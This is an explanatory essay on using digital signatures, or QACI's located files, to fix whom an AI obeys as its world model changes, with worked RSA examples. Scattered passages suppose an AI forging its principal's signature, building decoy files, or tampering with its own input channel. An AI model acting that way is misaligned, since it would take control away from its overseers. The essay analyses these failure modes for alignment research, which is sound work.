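# Whether cryptographic keys can reliably identify whom an AI should obey as the AI grows more capable

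## Digital signatures and the argument for naming a key instead of a person

A digital signature is a number attached to an electronic message that lets anyone confirm the message came from the holder of a particular secret. Phones check signatures before installing an update, and web browsers check them before trusting a bank's website. The same technique offers one answer to the AI safety question of how an AI should tell whose instructions count. Its designers could give it a cryptographic key and tell it to obey any instruction whose signature is valid for that key, instead of telling it to obey a certain person or institution.

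An AI's picture of the world changes as it learns, and a description of a person or an institution has to keep its meaning through those changes. The reason to consider naming a key instead is that checking a signature is arithmetic, which stays the same as the AI learns.

### The trouble with "obey the board"

An AI's principal is the person, group or institution whose instructions it should follow. If an AI lab tells its system to obey "the board of the lab", the board is the principal. The word comes from economics, where the principal–agent problem concerns someone who acts on another's behalf. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, borrowed it in *AI Corrigibility Debate* for the human or group of humans who should be in charge of AI. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals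 as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes models whose single overriding objective is to empower a designated human principal to guide and correct them. By design, such a model has no other objective to fall back on if it gets the principal wrong. Potham and Harms plan to compare several ways of storing what the model understands about its principal, among them a long-running conversation, a written prompt, changes to the model's weights and an external database. Each option they list amounts to a description of the principal and what the principal wants, and none is a cryptographic key.

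Applying a description takes judgement, and the rules for Claude illustrate how much. Whether someone counts as an operator (a business building on the model) or a user depends on their role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity they are. Where principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's "official processes" for making decisions have the final say. Claude should by default be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If someone steals the model, or a faction inside the company bypasses the official processes, the people giving the orders are no longer legitimate principals. These rules are sensible, but to follow them the model has to know what the company is, what its official processes are, and whether a given message came from them.

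The imaginary lab has the same problem with its board. Part of the problem is ordinary record-keeping, because members resign, new ones join, and anyone can type "this is the board speaking" into a chat window. A well-informed assistant might handle this part, as a good secretary does.

The harder part concerns the AI's world model, or ontology, which is the set of things and relations it uses to describe and predict the world. As an AI learns, it sometimes replaces the categories in its world model as well as adding facts. If its designers stated its goal in the old categories and the new model no longer contains them, the AI is in what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. The paper's example is a machine that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region at a steady temperature, which it represents in terms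 of how atoms move. If the machine switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what the goal requires.

Something similar could happen to a board without any new physics. An early version of the AI might represent the board as a short list of names. A later version might represent seven people who each rely heavily on AI advisers, a company that has split in two under different legal systems, a charter that both halves cite, and a vote that three of the seven dispute. Several of these partly match the old concept, but none matches it exactly. The instruction "obey the board" doesn't specify which one to pick, because whoever wrote it had the short list of names in mind.

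### How a signature scheme works

A signature is one kind of credential, which is something a recipient can check and takes to show that a message comes from the principal. Passwords and letterheads are credentials too. A simple one appears in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, which proposes that developers pick a string of text, the "honesty string", and commit to always telling AIs the truth in contexts, other than pre-training, where the developers have shown them that string. A fixed string is easy to use, but anyone who has seen it can paste it above their own message.

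Signatures avoid this because each one depends on the message it signs. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, defines them in the standard way.

- **Key generation** takes a number that fixes the level of security (roughly, how long the keys will be), makes some random choices, and outputs a matched pair: a secret key and a public key.
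- **Signing** takes the secret key and a message and outputs a signature.
- **Checking** takes the public key, a message and a signature and outputs a single bit: 1 for valid, 0 for invalid. The usual notation is Verify(public key, message, signature).

After the key pair is generated, the secret key is used only for signing. Anyone can run the check, since all three of its inputs can be public. Signatures made with the secret key must pass the check under the matching public key, except with a probability too small to matter. The scheme must also be unforgeable, which means roughly that nobody without the secret key can feasibly compute a valid signature on a new message.

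### An example small enough to check by hand

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, is named after its inventors, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. It needs only multiplication and remainders. The expression "a mod n" means the remainder after dividing a by n.

Take the public key (3233, 17). The first number is the modulus, the one to divide by, and the second is the public exponent. The matching secret is another exponent, 2753. Let the message be the number 65, which happens to be the standard computer code for a capital A. To sign it, the holder of the secret raises the message to the secret exponent and keeps the remainder:

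65^2753 mod 3233 = 588.

So the signature is 588. Somebody who receives the pair (65, 588) and knows the public key raises the signature to the public exponent and looks at whether the message comes back. Repeated squaring makes this quick. Modulo 3233, the square of 588 is 3046, its fourth power is 2639, its eighth power is 439 and its sixteenth power is 1974. One more multiplication by 588 gives the seventeenth power:

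588^17 mod 3233 = 65.

The result matches the message, so the check returns 1. If someone had changed the message to 66 on the way, the recipient would compare 65 with 66, and the check would return 0.

The two exponents, 17 and 2753, undo each other because their product, 46,801, is one more than a multiple of 3120 (15 × 3120 + 1). The number 3120 comes from the modulus, 3233, which is the product of the primes 61 and 53. Subtracting one from each prime and multiplying gives 60 × 52 = 3120. A theorem of Euler's implies that, modulo 3233, raising any number to a power one more than a multiple of 3120 gives the same number back. Signing 65 and then checking the signature raises 65 to the power 46,801 in total, so the result is 65.

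It also means that anyone who can factor the modulus can work out the secret. An attacker who tries the primes in order, starting from 2, reaches 53 on the sixteenth attempt and finds that it divides 3233 exactly, leaving 61. The attacker then computes 3120 and looks for a number that, multiplied by 17, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3120. Euclid's algorithm finds one in three divisions, in the form 2 × 3120 − 367 × 17 = 1. The number is −367, and adding 3120 gives 2753, the board's secret exponent, with which the attacker can sign anything. Real RSA keys use a modulus of six hundred digits or more, and the scheme fails if somebody can factor numbers of that size.

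This bare version of RSA has another hole, and it needs no factoring at all. An attacker can begin with the signature and work backwards to a message. Let the signature be 2. Then 2^17 is 131,072, and

2^17 mod 3233 = 1752.

The pair (message 1752, signature 2) therefore passes the check, even though nobody signed 1752 and the secret exponent was never used. The attacker didn't get to choose the message, and most messages made this way will be gibberish, but an AI whose rule is to obey anything that passes would have to treat this one as an order. An attacker can also combine a forgery with a genuine signature. Multiplying the messages 65 and 1752, and their signatures 588 and 2, modulo 3233 gives another valid pair, (725, 1176).

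Real schemes prevent these forgeries by hashing the message first. A hash function turns a message of any length into a number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given output, or two messages that produce the same one. The signer applies the secret exponent to the hash, usually after padding it to the size of the modulus. The checker raises the signature to the public exponent and compares the result with the hash. An attacker can still begin with the signature 2 and arrive at 1752, but must then find a message whose hash is 1752. With only 3233 possible values, that would take a few thousand guesses. With a 256-bit hash, which is common in practice, the expected number of guesses is about 2^256, a number with 78 digits. The multiplication trick fails for the same reason, because the attacker cannot feasibly find a message whose hash is the product of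 two other hashes.

The toy forgery also shows that a pair can pass the check without anybody having used the secret key on the message. In a good scheme, a pair that passes was made with the key, but only because forging is difficult, since the definition of the check doesn't guarantee it.

### An AI that obeys a key

The lab can now try again with a real signature scheme, including hashing. It generates a key pair and gives the secret key to the board, which keeps it in a secure device and uses it only after a vote. It gives the AI the public key and a rule to follow the instruction in any message that arrives with a signature for which Verify(public key, message, signature) returns 1. A rule like this is a key-based pointer, because it picks out the principal by a key without using the words "board" or "lab".

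The signature check works on strings of bits, so the lab has to fix exactly how an instruction turns into bits. Chepuri and Srivastava require a canonical encoding, in which the same instruction always produces the same string, and the operator signs a hash of that encoding instead of the original English sentence. The lab also has to guard against replayed instructions. A message and signature that pass the check today will still pass in ten years, so anyone who recorded the board's order to resume a project could play it back after the board had changed its mind. The robot design guards against this by including an expiry time and a single-use number in the message, and the board can do the same.

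This arrangement removes much of the secretary's work. When members resign, the board hands the device to their successors, and the public key in the AI's rule stays the same. An impostor can't pass the signature check by typing the names of all seven members into a chat window. If the company splits, the AI can run the check without deciding which half inherited the charter.

Naming a key has a larger attraction if the AI's world model changes. Suppose the AI comes to think that boards, companies and perhaps even persons are crude categories, and stops using them. Dividing 588^17 by 3233 would still leave a remainder of 65, and no discovery in physics or sociology could change that. If the goal rests on such a computation, it seems the AI can revise everything else it believes and still use the goal to decide what to do.

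### The argument in four premises

That thought runs several claims together. Set out one by one, they are:

1. The signature check is a fixed computation. Given the same public key, message and signature, it returns the same bit whoever runs it and whatever they believe about the world.
2. The AI's concept of a "validly signed instruction" stays tied to that computation, applied to the message and signature that really arrive at its input.
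3. Nobody without the secret key can produce a signature that passes the check on a new instruction.
4. Whoever controls the secret key is the intended principal.

The conclusion is that an AI whose goal is to follow validly signed instructions will keep obeying its intended principal, and nobody else, however much its world model changes.

Suppose the AI, after years of learning, treats some instruction as binding. By the second premise, the check returned 1 on that instruction when it arrived. By the first, this is the same check the lab chose at the beginning. By the third, the signature came from someone with the secret key, and by the fourth, that someone is the board. Conversely, if the board signs a new instruction and it reaches the AI, the signature passes the check, because genuine signatures do, and the AI recognises the instruction as one it should follow.

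The second premise specifies the real input because an AI could run the check without error and still have a goal that has drifted to something nearby, such as following instructions that it expects would pass, or that passed in a simulation it ran. This is also the premise that an ontological crisis would threaten, since that premise concerns what one of the AI's concepts refers to. Growing capability affects the third premise differently, because a more capable AI may be better at breaking codes. "Nobody" in the third premise has to include the AI itself, since an AI that could forge the board's signature could write its own orders.

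The argument as a whole is reconstructed from claims that various people have made, mostly for other purposes, so it would be unfair to attribute its conclusion to any of them.

The first premise is nearly part of the definition of a signature scheme. Chepuri and Srivastava used it in practice. When they swapped one language model for another as the robot's planner, the two models behaved quite differently under attack, but the rule for accepting or rejecting an action stayed the same. The closest idea to the second premise is a suggestion that de Blanc mentions and finds unsatisfactory, which is to define an agent's goal entirely in terms of its percepts (the raw input symbols it receives), because the set of possible inputs doesn't change when the world model does. That claim is about inputs in general and is weaker than the claim that a concept like "validly signed" would stay fixed.

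People state the third premise much more boldly. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents digital identities, makes cryptographic identity the main anchor of trust for them and says that an attacker without the private key cannot forge signatures that pass the check. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) hold that cryptographic guarantees stand however intelligent the adversary is, as long as the underlying mathematical assumptions remain true and no secret key leaks.

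Versions of the fourth premise appear in work on legal responsibility for AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes entities called A-corps that sign every action with a key or token. After a network break-in, investigators could follow the token back through a chain of delegation to a master key, and from there identify the A-corp and its human principal. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each grant of authority to an AI agent carry a unique cryptographic link to the digital identity of the human who granted it. In both proposals, an AI agent shows its credentials to outsiders, such as a website or an investigator, to prove whom it acts for, whereas in the lab's case the humans present the credential and the AI checks it. The two proposals and the lab's argument all assume that a key leads back to the right human.

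Writers who describe only what a signature establishes tend to claim less. Chepuri and Srivastava say a valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key approved the message and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the instruction is safe or well written. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) makes an even narrower claim, that signatures certify that the sender of a message knew a certain key. The fourth premise adds the inference that whoever knew the key was the lab's board.

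## Bits and raw inputs as fixed points when a world model changes

The argument's first premise is that the signature check is a fixed computation. The best case for this starts with the check's inputs, which are three strings of bits. The check treats them as whole numbers and does a finite amount of arithmetic, so we can specify it without a theory of matter or of companies.

Unlike a signature check, most identity checks depend on how the physical world behaves. A wax seal shows who sent a letter only if wax and metal behave in certain ways, so a discovery about how to make moulds can change what a matching seal proves. Only a change in mathematics could threaten a signature check in this way. Mathematicians rebuilt the foundations of their subject in the early twentieth century after finding paradoxes in set theory, but multiplying two whole numbers still gave the same result. A very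 capable AI might prefer foundations that no human has thought of, but if they implied a different result for a signature check, it could find the mistake by doing the arithmetic step by step.

The lab has to specify the exact checking program, because two programs written from the same description may treat a malformed signature differently. A memory fault can also turn a 1 into a 0, so a careful AI would run the check more than once. Both are ordinary engineering problems that don't get worse as the AI learns.

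The premise is very secure but narrow, because it concerns a function, whereas an AI's goal has to concern things that happen. It is harder to say how firmly a fixed function on bits can hold a goal in place. De Blanc's paper on ontological crises helps with this question, because he works out in detail what happens to a goal that is not tied to such a function.

### Translating a goal into a new model

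In de Blanc's set-up, the agent models its environment as a machine that is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends out a motor symbol, which is an action such as "left". The machine moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, then sends back a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend on the new state. A model with n states therefore consists of an n × n table of transition probabilities, T^x, for each action x, and a table, A, giving the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

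A programmer who understands this model can write the goal by hand as a utility function U that scores every state. Later the agent comes to prefer a new model, O₁, to the old one, O₀. U scores only the states of O₀, so by itself it gives the agent no reason to prefer one state of O₁ to another.

De Blanc's remedy is a map φ from new states to old ones. Often no single old state corresponds to a new one, so φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The agent then scores the new state by averaging the old states' scores, weighted by those probabilities.

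That leaves the problem of choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels on their states. If the models are identical apart from the labels, φ should match each state to its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should nearly do so. He expects the two models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. That is reasonable for a small correction but more doubtful for the move from classical to quantum physics, which is his own example of a crisis.

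To turn this into something a computer can optimise, he adds a second map from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it needn't be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model stand in for the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what action x does in the new model. It could translate its present state into the old model with φ, let the old model make the prediction, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. The best pair of maps is the one that minimises the total disagreement:

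Σₓ D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here Σₓ means a sum over all actions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the two tables. It is zero when two probability distributions agree, and it grows large when the approximation gives a low probability to something that the original makes likely. (The formula printed in the paper has one map too many in each of the sensor terms, so that the sizes of the tables don't match. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

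### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

Intuitively, the agent should now stand at the new right end. De Blanc allows that one step short of the end is just about defensible, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought, and he finds any other answer strange. His program began from random maps and improved them by small changes, a method called hill-climbing. It got stuck on several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

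| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old place 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old place 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old place 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old place 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old places a new place corresponds to. The old goal gave old place 4 a score of 1 and the others 0. To score a new place, the agent multiplies each entry in its column by the corresponding old place's score and adds up the results. New place 5 gets 1 and the rest get 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as it should.

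If the designers had instead wanted the agent to stand in old place 2, the same table would give new scores of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The middle of the corridor, which the designers never knew existed, would be worth about half as much as the target, and the old goal doesn't determine whether that is right.

Translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle, though De Blanc makes the claim without this qualification. By his own figures, an agent that starts in new place 3 and makes the round trip has only a 28% chance of returning to place 3 and about a 36% chance of landing on each of its neighbours.

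The ends survive so well because the agent can sense them. One sensor symbol means "right end" in both models, and only one place in each model produces it, so any map that matched the right end to another place would predict the wrong symbol. The motor symbols also help, because "left" and "right" keep their meanings. If the agent lost track of which sensor symbol went with which end and which motor symbol went with which direction, the mirror image of φ would fit equally well, and the goal might end up at the wrong end of the corridor. Much of what looks like translation between the two models therefore depends on inputs and outputs that stay the same.

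Intermediate scores are a worry for an AI told to obey the board. If the company splits in two, a map of this kind might give each new company a score of about 0.5. That is a fair summary of the situation, but it doesn't help the AI choose between the two companies when they give opposite orders.

De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. He calls it ad hoc, and it covers only finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open how to treat models with continuous quantities or time steps of different lengths, and what to do when the agent's sensors or motors are replaced.

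### Defining the goal on inputs

One way to avoid the translation problem is to define the goal directly on the fixed sensor symbols. De Blanc's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. One part of AIXI's input is a reward channel, and AIXI always tries to maximise the numbers that arrive there. Its model of what causes those numbers may change completely, but the set of possible input sequences stays the same, so the goal never needs translating.

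De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and it comes from a system that is outside the agent's goal and that the agent may try to manipulate. He would rather put what the builders want directly into the utility function.

A key-based pointer avoids this problem in the same way. The message and the signature are both inputs, and the lab's AI decides whom to obey by computing a function of them, so the pointer doesn't need to be translated either when the AI's world model changes.

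The signature check also answers part of de Blanc's objection. Anyone with access to AIXI's reward channel can write a large number into it. Someone with access to the input of the lab's AI can write anything there, but without the secret key they can't create a new order that passes the check, provided signatures are unforgeable. They can still block real orders, and an AI rewarded for obeying has its own reasons to interfere with its input.

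The other difference from AIXI is that a reward is just a number to maximize, while a signed order has content. Suppose the board signs "keep the server room at 20 degrees". The AI can verify from the signature that the order is genuine, but to carry it out, it still has to decide what a temperature is. If it has just moved to quantum physics, it faces exactly the problem de Blanc began with. A fixed check can settle who gave the order but not what the order asks for, though the board can at least sign a clarification.

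De Blanc explicitly assumes that the motor and sensor alphabets (the sets of possible symbols) are fixed properties of the agent's body, and he doesn't consider models with different ones. The key-based pointer relies on the same assumption, which is unsafe for a system meant to last for years because the lab will replace the AI's input hardware. It may also add cameras and microphones, or change the format in which text arrives.

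In the small RSA example, the board signed the number 65, the usual computer code for a capital A, and the signature was 588. Some IBM mainframes use a different code, called EBCDIC, in which a capital A is 193. Suppose the lab moves the AI to one of these machines. The board sends the same letter with the same signature, and the AI raises 588 to the seventeenth power, gets 65, compares it with 193 and rejects the order. The arithmetic is right, and the premise about the fixed check still holds, because it covers only identical bits and the new machine encodes the letter as different bits.

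An engineer would fix this with a converter that turns the new codes into the old ones before the check. That works, but whether an order is valid then depends on the converter as well as the check, and somebody has to decide which new inputs count as the old ones each time the hardware changes. This decision is trivial for text codes. It is harder if the AI's successor takes in another neural network's internal signals and has no separate step at which text arrives, because the lab would have to decide which pattern in those signals is the message. This is a small version of de Blanc's translation problem, applied to inputs.

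### A long file as a coordinate

De Blanc wanted goals to concern the world, but the bits in a reward channel concern only the agent's own wiring. The most developed attempt to use data as an anchor, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), relies instead on bits out in the world, on people's hard drives. *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, by Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, sets out the mathematics. Both worked at Orthogonal, a non-profit research group in Europe. In its founding statement, *Orthogonal*, Leake made QACI the group's main agenda and expected significant progress within months to years. The group's wider plan was to write a goal in pure mathematics and, separately, to design an AI that could pursue any goal written that way.

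Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* has the clearest explanation of the proposal. Someone generates a random file several gigabytes long and looks at it immediately. They have already decided that if it contains a readable question, they will think about it for a week or so and save an answer. The file is noise, so they do nothing. The AI's goal refers to the answer they would have given if the file had contained a certain question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The AI estimates that answer, picks one action that scores well by it, and stops.

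Like the public key in the lab's rule, the file picks out a principal without describing them. Here the principal is whoever was sitting at that computer. Leake took the idea of locating the user from an earlier proposal called PreDCA, which searches for a program that behaves like an agent and has had a large causal influence on the AI. Leake chose to search for a string of bits instead because a string is less abstract and information theory can be used to establish something definite about it.

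In the formal version, Leake and Persson first define the search space as every universe that a computer could run, each with a starting state and a rule for computing what comes next. Every universe gets some weight. Within a universe, the moment after n steps gets a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)², so later moments count for less. Leake preferred this to halving the weight at every step, which would leave almost no weight for a universe as old as ours. They assume a quantum computer because an ordinary one might need exponentially long to run a universe like ours.

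QACI aims to handle ontological crises by using one fixed mathematical expression that already covers classical universes, quantum universes and a great many others. If the AI gives up classical physics, it revises its guess about which of these universes contain the file, but the expression doesn't change. Nobody could ever compute the expression. Leake accepts this and relies on the AI to make good guesses about it, much as a person can guess what a friend is thinking without simulating the universe from the beginning.

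To find the file, Leake and Persson use pairs of programs, f and g. Program f splits the complete state of a universe into the file and everything else. Program g puts the two back together and can insert a different file of the same length. For example, suppose a universe's state is just ten bits, 0010110100, and the file contains 1011. One possible f extracts the third to sixth bits, which are 1011, and sets aside the other six. If g then inserts 0110, the result is 0001100100, the state of a universe in which the file contains 0110 instead. Leake and Persson require f to recover any file of that length that g inserts.

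Many pairs will satisfy this, so the formula weights each one. Shorter programs get more weight, as do faster ones. A pair also gets more weight if the altered universe shares most of its past with the original, because the aim is to change the file and nothing earlier. The result is a weighted list of places where the file might be, each with its own instructions for replacing it.

Leake and Persson specify causal order with two more very large files, which they call observations. The first is created before the random file, and the second after it but before the AI launches. They suggest filling the observations with a copy of Wikipedia, large parts of the internet, the AI's own code and an explanation of the plan, so that together they identify our world. The formula looks for the random file in the future of the first observation, then discards any combination in which the second observation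 doesn't come later than the random file.

Once the file is located, g overwrites it with the question. The altered universe then runs forward, and another search looks for the answer. That universe contains many strings that could pass for an answer, so the person has to tag the real one with a hash of the answer and the question together, 2^31 bits long (about 268 megabytes). Leake and Persson call this signing. One reader of their post couldn't see why the scheme needed any cryptography. Leake's dialogue explains that without the tag, the search would return whichever string was easiest to find.

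Making the tag takes computing power but no secret, so it isn't a digital signature in the usual sense. Leake and Persson therefore need a hash that people can compute but the AI can't, by any method. They suggest one that requires a quantum computer, with the AI confined to ordinary computers. The scheme was meant to rest on the location of data, but it also rests on this hardness assumption, which is a strong one because the AI is meant to be far more capable than the people who choose the hash.

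In the last step, a program interprets the answer as a mathematical function that scores every possible action between 0 and 1. It ignores answers it can't parse. A valid answer can include further questions for the same person at the same moment, so they can in effect pass notes to themselves for as long as they need. The formula averages each action's scores over all the places where the question might be, and the AI looks for an action with a high average.

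### Accidental matches

The search can find the wrong thing by accident, which Leake calls a naive mislocation. In an earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake expects f to return garbage in the vast majority of other worlds, and hopes that the garbage answers point in no particular direction, so that the correct locations outweigh them in the average.

A file's length is its main protection against accidental matches. A random string of k bits matches the contents of any one site by accident with probability 2^-k, where a site means one place to look and one way to read it. With N sites, the expected number of accidental matches is N × 2^-k. For 16 bits and a million sites that is about 15, so a 16-bit file is far too short. For 64 bits and the same million sites it is about 5 × 10^-14. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so 10^100 sites is a generous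 allowance. Even with that many, the expected number of accidental matches for a 1,000-bit string is about 10^-201. A one-gigabyte file has eight billion bits, so an accidental match is far less likely still.

Using a file as large as a gigabyte also helps guard against another way the search can go wrong. In the ten-bit universe, a different f could read the first four bits, 0010, and flip the first and last of them, which also gives 1011. This f can read back anything that a matching g inserts, so it meets the formal requirement even though it reads the wrong place. An f like this can use any site if its program stores the pattern of flips. For a file of k bits, the pattern generally takes about k bits to store, and each extra bit of program at least halves the program's weight. So the false f has less weight than the true one only if the file is longer than the directions for finding it.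 Those directions may be long, because they have to lead from the basic physics of a universe to one computer's memory. Several gigabytes should be more than enough.

For a similar reason, Leake's dialogue rejects letting the programs share information with the observation files. A program could then return the observations from its own store without looking for them in the world.

### Deliberate copies

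This arithmetic doesn't apply to someone who copies the file, because a copy matches with probability 1 whatever its length. Leake calls the resulting errors adversarial mislocations and expects them mainly from other powerful AIs, whether built on Earth or by aliens. An AI that wanted an easier task could fill its surroundings with copies of the file, each beside a fake person who gives whatever answer suits the AI.

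The proposed defence is to find the first instance of the AI and count only question-and-answer intervals that came before it, because an AI can't put a decoy into its own past. Leake and Persson approximate this with the second observation, which they make before the launch and which must come after the question. Their formula puts no such condition on the answer. For that, they rely on the hash, which takes a lot of computation, and on a rule that keeps only the moments with the highest weight for each pair of programs. Those should be the nearest moments.

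That rule looks weak. It compares different moments for one pair of programs, but a decoy somewhere else can have its own pair. Later moments count for less, but only by the square of the delay, so a decoy that appears a billion times later than the real answer loses a factor of 10^18, or about 2^60. A program gains at least a factor of two for every bit it saves, so a decoy that took sixty fewer bits to locate would make up the difference. Sixty bits is less than eight characters of text, and an AI that controlled a large region of space could surely make something easier to find than a file on one person's laptop. If so, the hash provides nearly all the protection for the answer.

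Leake's list of open problems includes two that the filter doesn't address. The first is that somebody might launch a dangerous AI during the week in which the imagined person is thinking, before the answer exists. The second comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome of a random quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. Aliens could generate random strings and build a decoy around whatever came up. For a given file of k bits, they would match it in a fraction 2^-k of their branches. But if the original file also came from quantum noise, it took that particular value in only 2^-k of ours. A longer file makes both fractions smaller and leaves their ratio unchanged. Leake asks whether somebody who knows more physics could say if this lets aliens forge any file at all. The observations might help, because Wikipedia isn't random, though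 aliens who could simulate Earth could copy that too.

### What became of QACI

QACI has drawn little outside criticism. One reader of the dialogue objected that the scheme places so many constraints on the AI that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked at all. The reader wanted a system that starts working gradually and that people can turn up just far enough. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to test a pointer before relying on it. It applies less to a key-based pointer, because even a very simple program can refuse an unsigned order.

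The most damaging doubts come from Leake's follow-up, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, which considers an AI that keeps estimating what its user's past self would add to a conversation after long reflection. The scheme can fail if the weights on hypotheses about that user are dominated by "demons", which are hypotheses containing agents who try to steer whoever takes the hypothesis seriously. Leake suspects the solution is to set the initial weights on hypotheses by something other than program length. A reader asked whether this replacement would fail if the user made a basic mistake that nobody noticed. If Leake is right about the demons, the problem is in QACI's foundations, because its formula uses program length to decide where to look for the file.

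At the end of 2024, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) still listed QACI as a live agenda. The entry gave a headcount of one to ten people, $55,000 in announced funding for 2023 and 2024, and one output that year, the post about demons. It listed no critiques ("none found"), but the compilers spent only about an hour on each entry, so that probably reflects a lack of attention more than a lack of flaws. The next edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), doesn't include QACI among its theoretical agendas, the groups without public output, or the abandoned work. It does include newer research on de Blanc's problem, such as a paper by John Wentworth and David Lorell on variables that stay stable from one ontology to another.

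### Copying a file and copying a signature

QACI and the key-based pointer both identify a principal by a string of bits, but a copy of that string is much more useful to an attacker in QACI, which uses the file to locate the person beside it. An attacker who builds convincing surroundings for a copy can choose that person, and needs only the computationally intensive hash to choose the answer as well.

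A signature is valid only for the message it signs, so an attacker who copies the pair (65, 588) can't attach the signature to a different order. The attacker can only resend an old order that the board signed, and the lab's guards against replay block that. The lab's AI doesn't need to search the universe for the original pair, since it obeys any order whose signature checks out at its own input. The threats from fake places and alien laptops therefore don't arise in the same form.

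The lab gives up any information about location. The check returns 1 for (65, 588) whether the pair comes from the board's own device, from a recording, or from a scene the AI makes up in a simulation, because the three strings are the same in every case.

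## What "validly signed" refers to inside an AI's world model

The argument's second premise is that the AI's concept of a validly signed instruction stays tied to the signature check, run on the input the AI actually receives. But "validly signed" could refer to a fact about three numbers, a fact about what the seven board members want, or any of several things in between.

### Five things the phrase could mean

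Suppose the board signs an order, the order reaches the AI, and nothing goes wrong. Then all of these are true:

- The equation holds: Verify(public key, message, signature) equals 1 for these particular numbers.
- The checking program output 1.
- A pair that passes arrived at the AI's real input.
- Someone with the secret key signed this message.
- The rightful principal meant it.

For short, these are the equation, the output, the arrival, the signing and the intent. The equation is pure arithmetic, whereas the output is an event in one machine. The second premise is about the arrival, but the lab cares about the intent. Its argument connects the two in two steps. If nobody can forge signatures, the arrival implies the signing, and if only the board controls the key, the signing implies the intent.

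An AI could have a goal about any of the five, and on a normal day nobody would see a difference in its behaviour. The differences show up when something goes wrong:

| Case | Equation holds | Program output 1 | Passing pair reached the real input | Key-holder signed it | Principal means it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine order | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Replayed message | yes | yes | yes | yes, long ago | not any more |
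| Faulty checker accepts a blank signature | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Faulty checker rejects a genuine order | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Simulated input (an old order shown to a simulated copy of the AI) | yes | yes, in the simulation | no | yes, long ago | no |
| Computed forgery | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Stolen key | yes | yes | yes | yes, the thief | no |
| Coerced signer | yes | yes | yes | yes, under threat | no |

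The replay row assumes that the lab left out the expiry time and the single-use number. An AI whose goal is about what arrives at its input would obey a forger, a thief or a blackmailer as readily as the board, because in each case it receives a message and signature that pass the check.

Faulty checkers have existed in real software. A signature in ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve scheme, contains two numbers. If both are zero, the equation used to check the signature reduces to zero equals zero times something, which is true for any message and any key. The scheme's rules therefore forbid zeros, and the check as defined rejects such a signature. Schneier (2022), in *Java Cryptography Implementation Mistake Allows Digital-Signature Forgeries*, reported that Java's check had left out this rule from Java 15 onwards, so anyone could pass it with a signature of two zeros.

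The same mistake turned up in 2026 in the wolfSSL cryptographic library. Anthropic's bug report *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* says its model Claude Mythos Preview found that one of the library's checkers didn't test for zeros and would accept a forged signature on any message from any signer. The maintainers have since fixed it. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes another bug in the library, which let a certificate specify the hashing step used to check it. An attacker could specify a step that did nothing, so the program would check an empty hash whatever the certificate contained. Checkers can also reject valid signatures. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a function that rejected about 75% of them in one form of ECDSA.

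None of these bugs changed the mathematics. An AI with a goal about the equation would refuse an order with a blank signature, while an AI with a goal about the output would carry it out.

### Why ordinary training leaves the meaning open

Suppose the lab trains its AI by showing it many messages and rewarding it for following the signed ones. In ordinary data, almost every signed message is a genuine order, so all five statements are true of it, and all five are false of unsigned messages. The AI therefore earns the same reward whichever of the five statements its goal is about.

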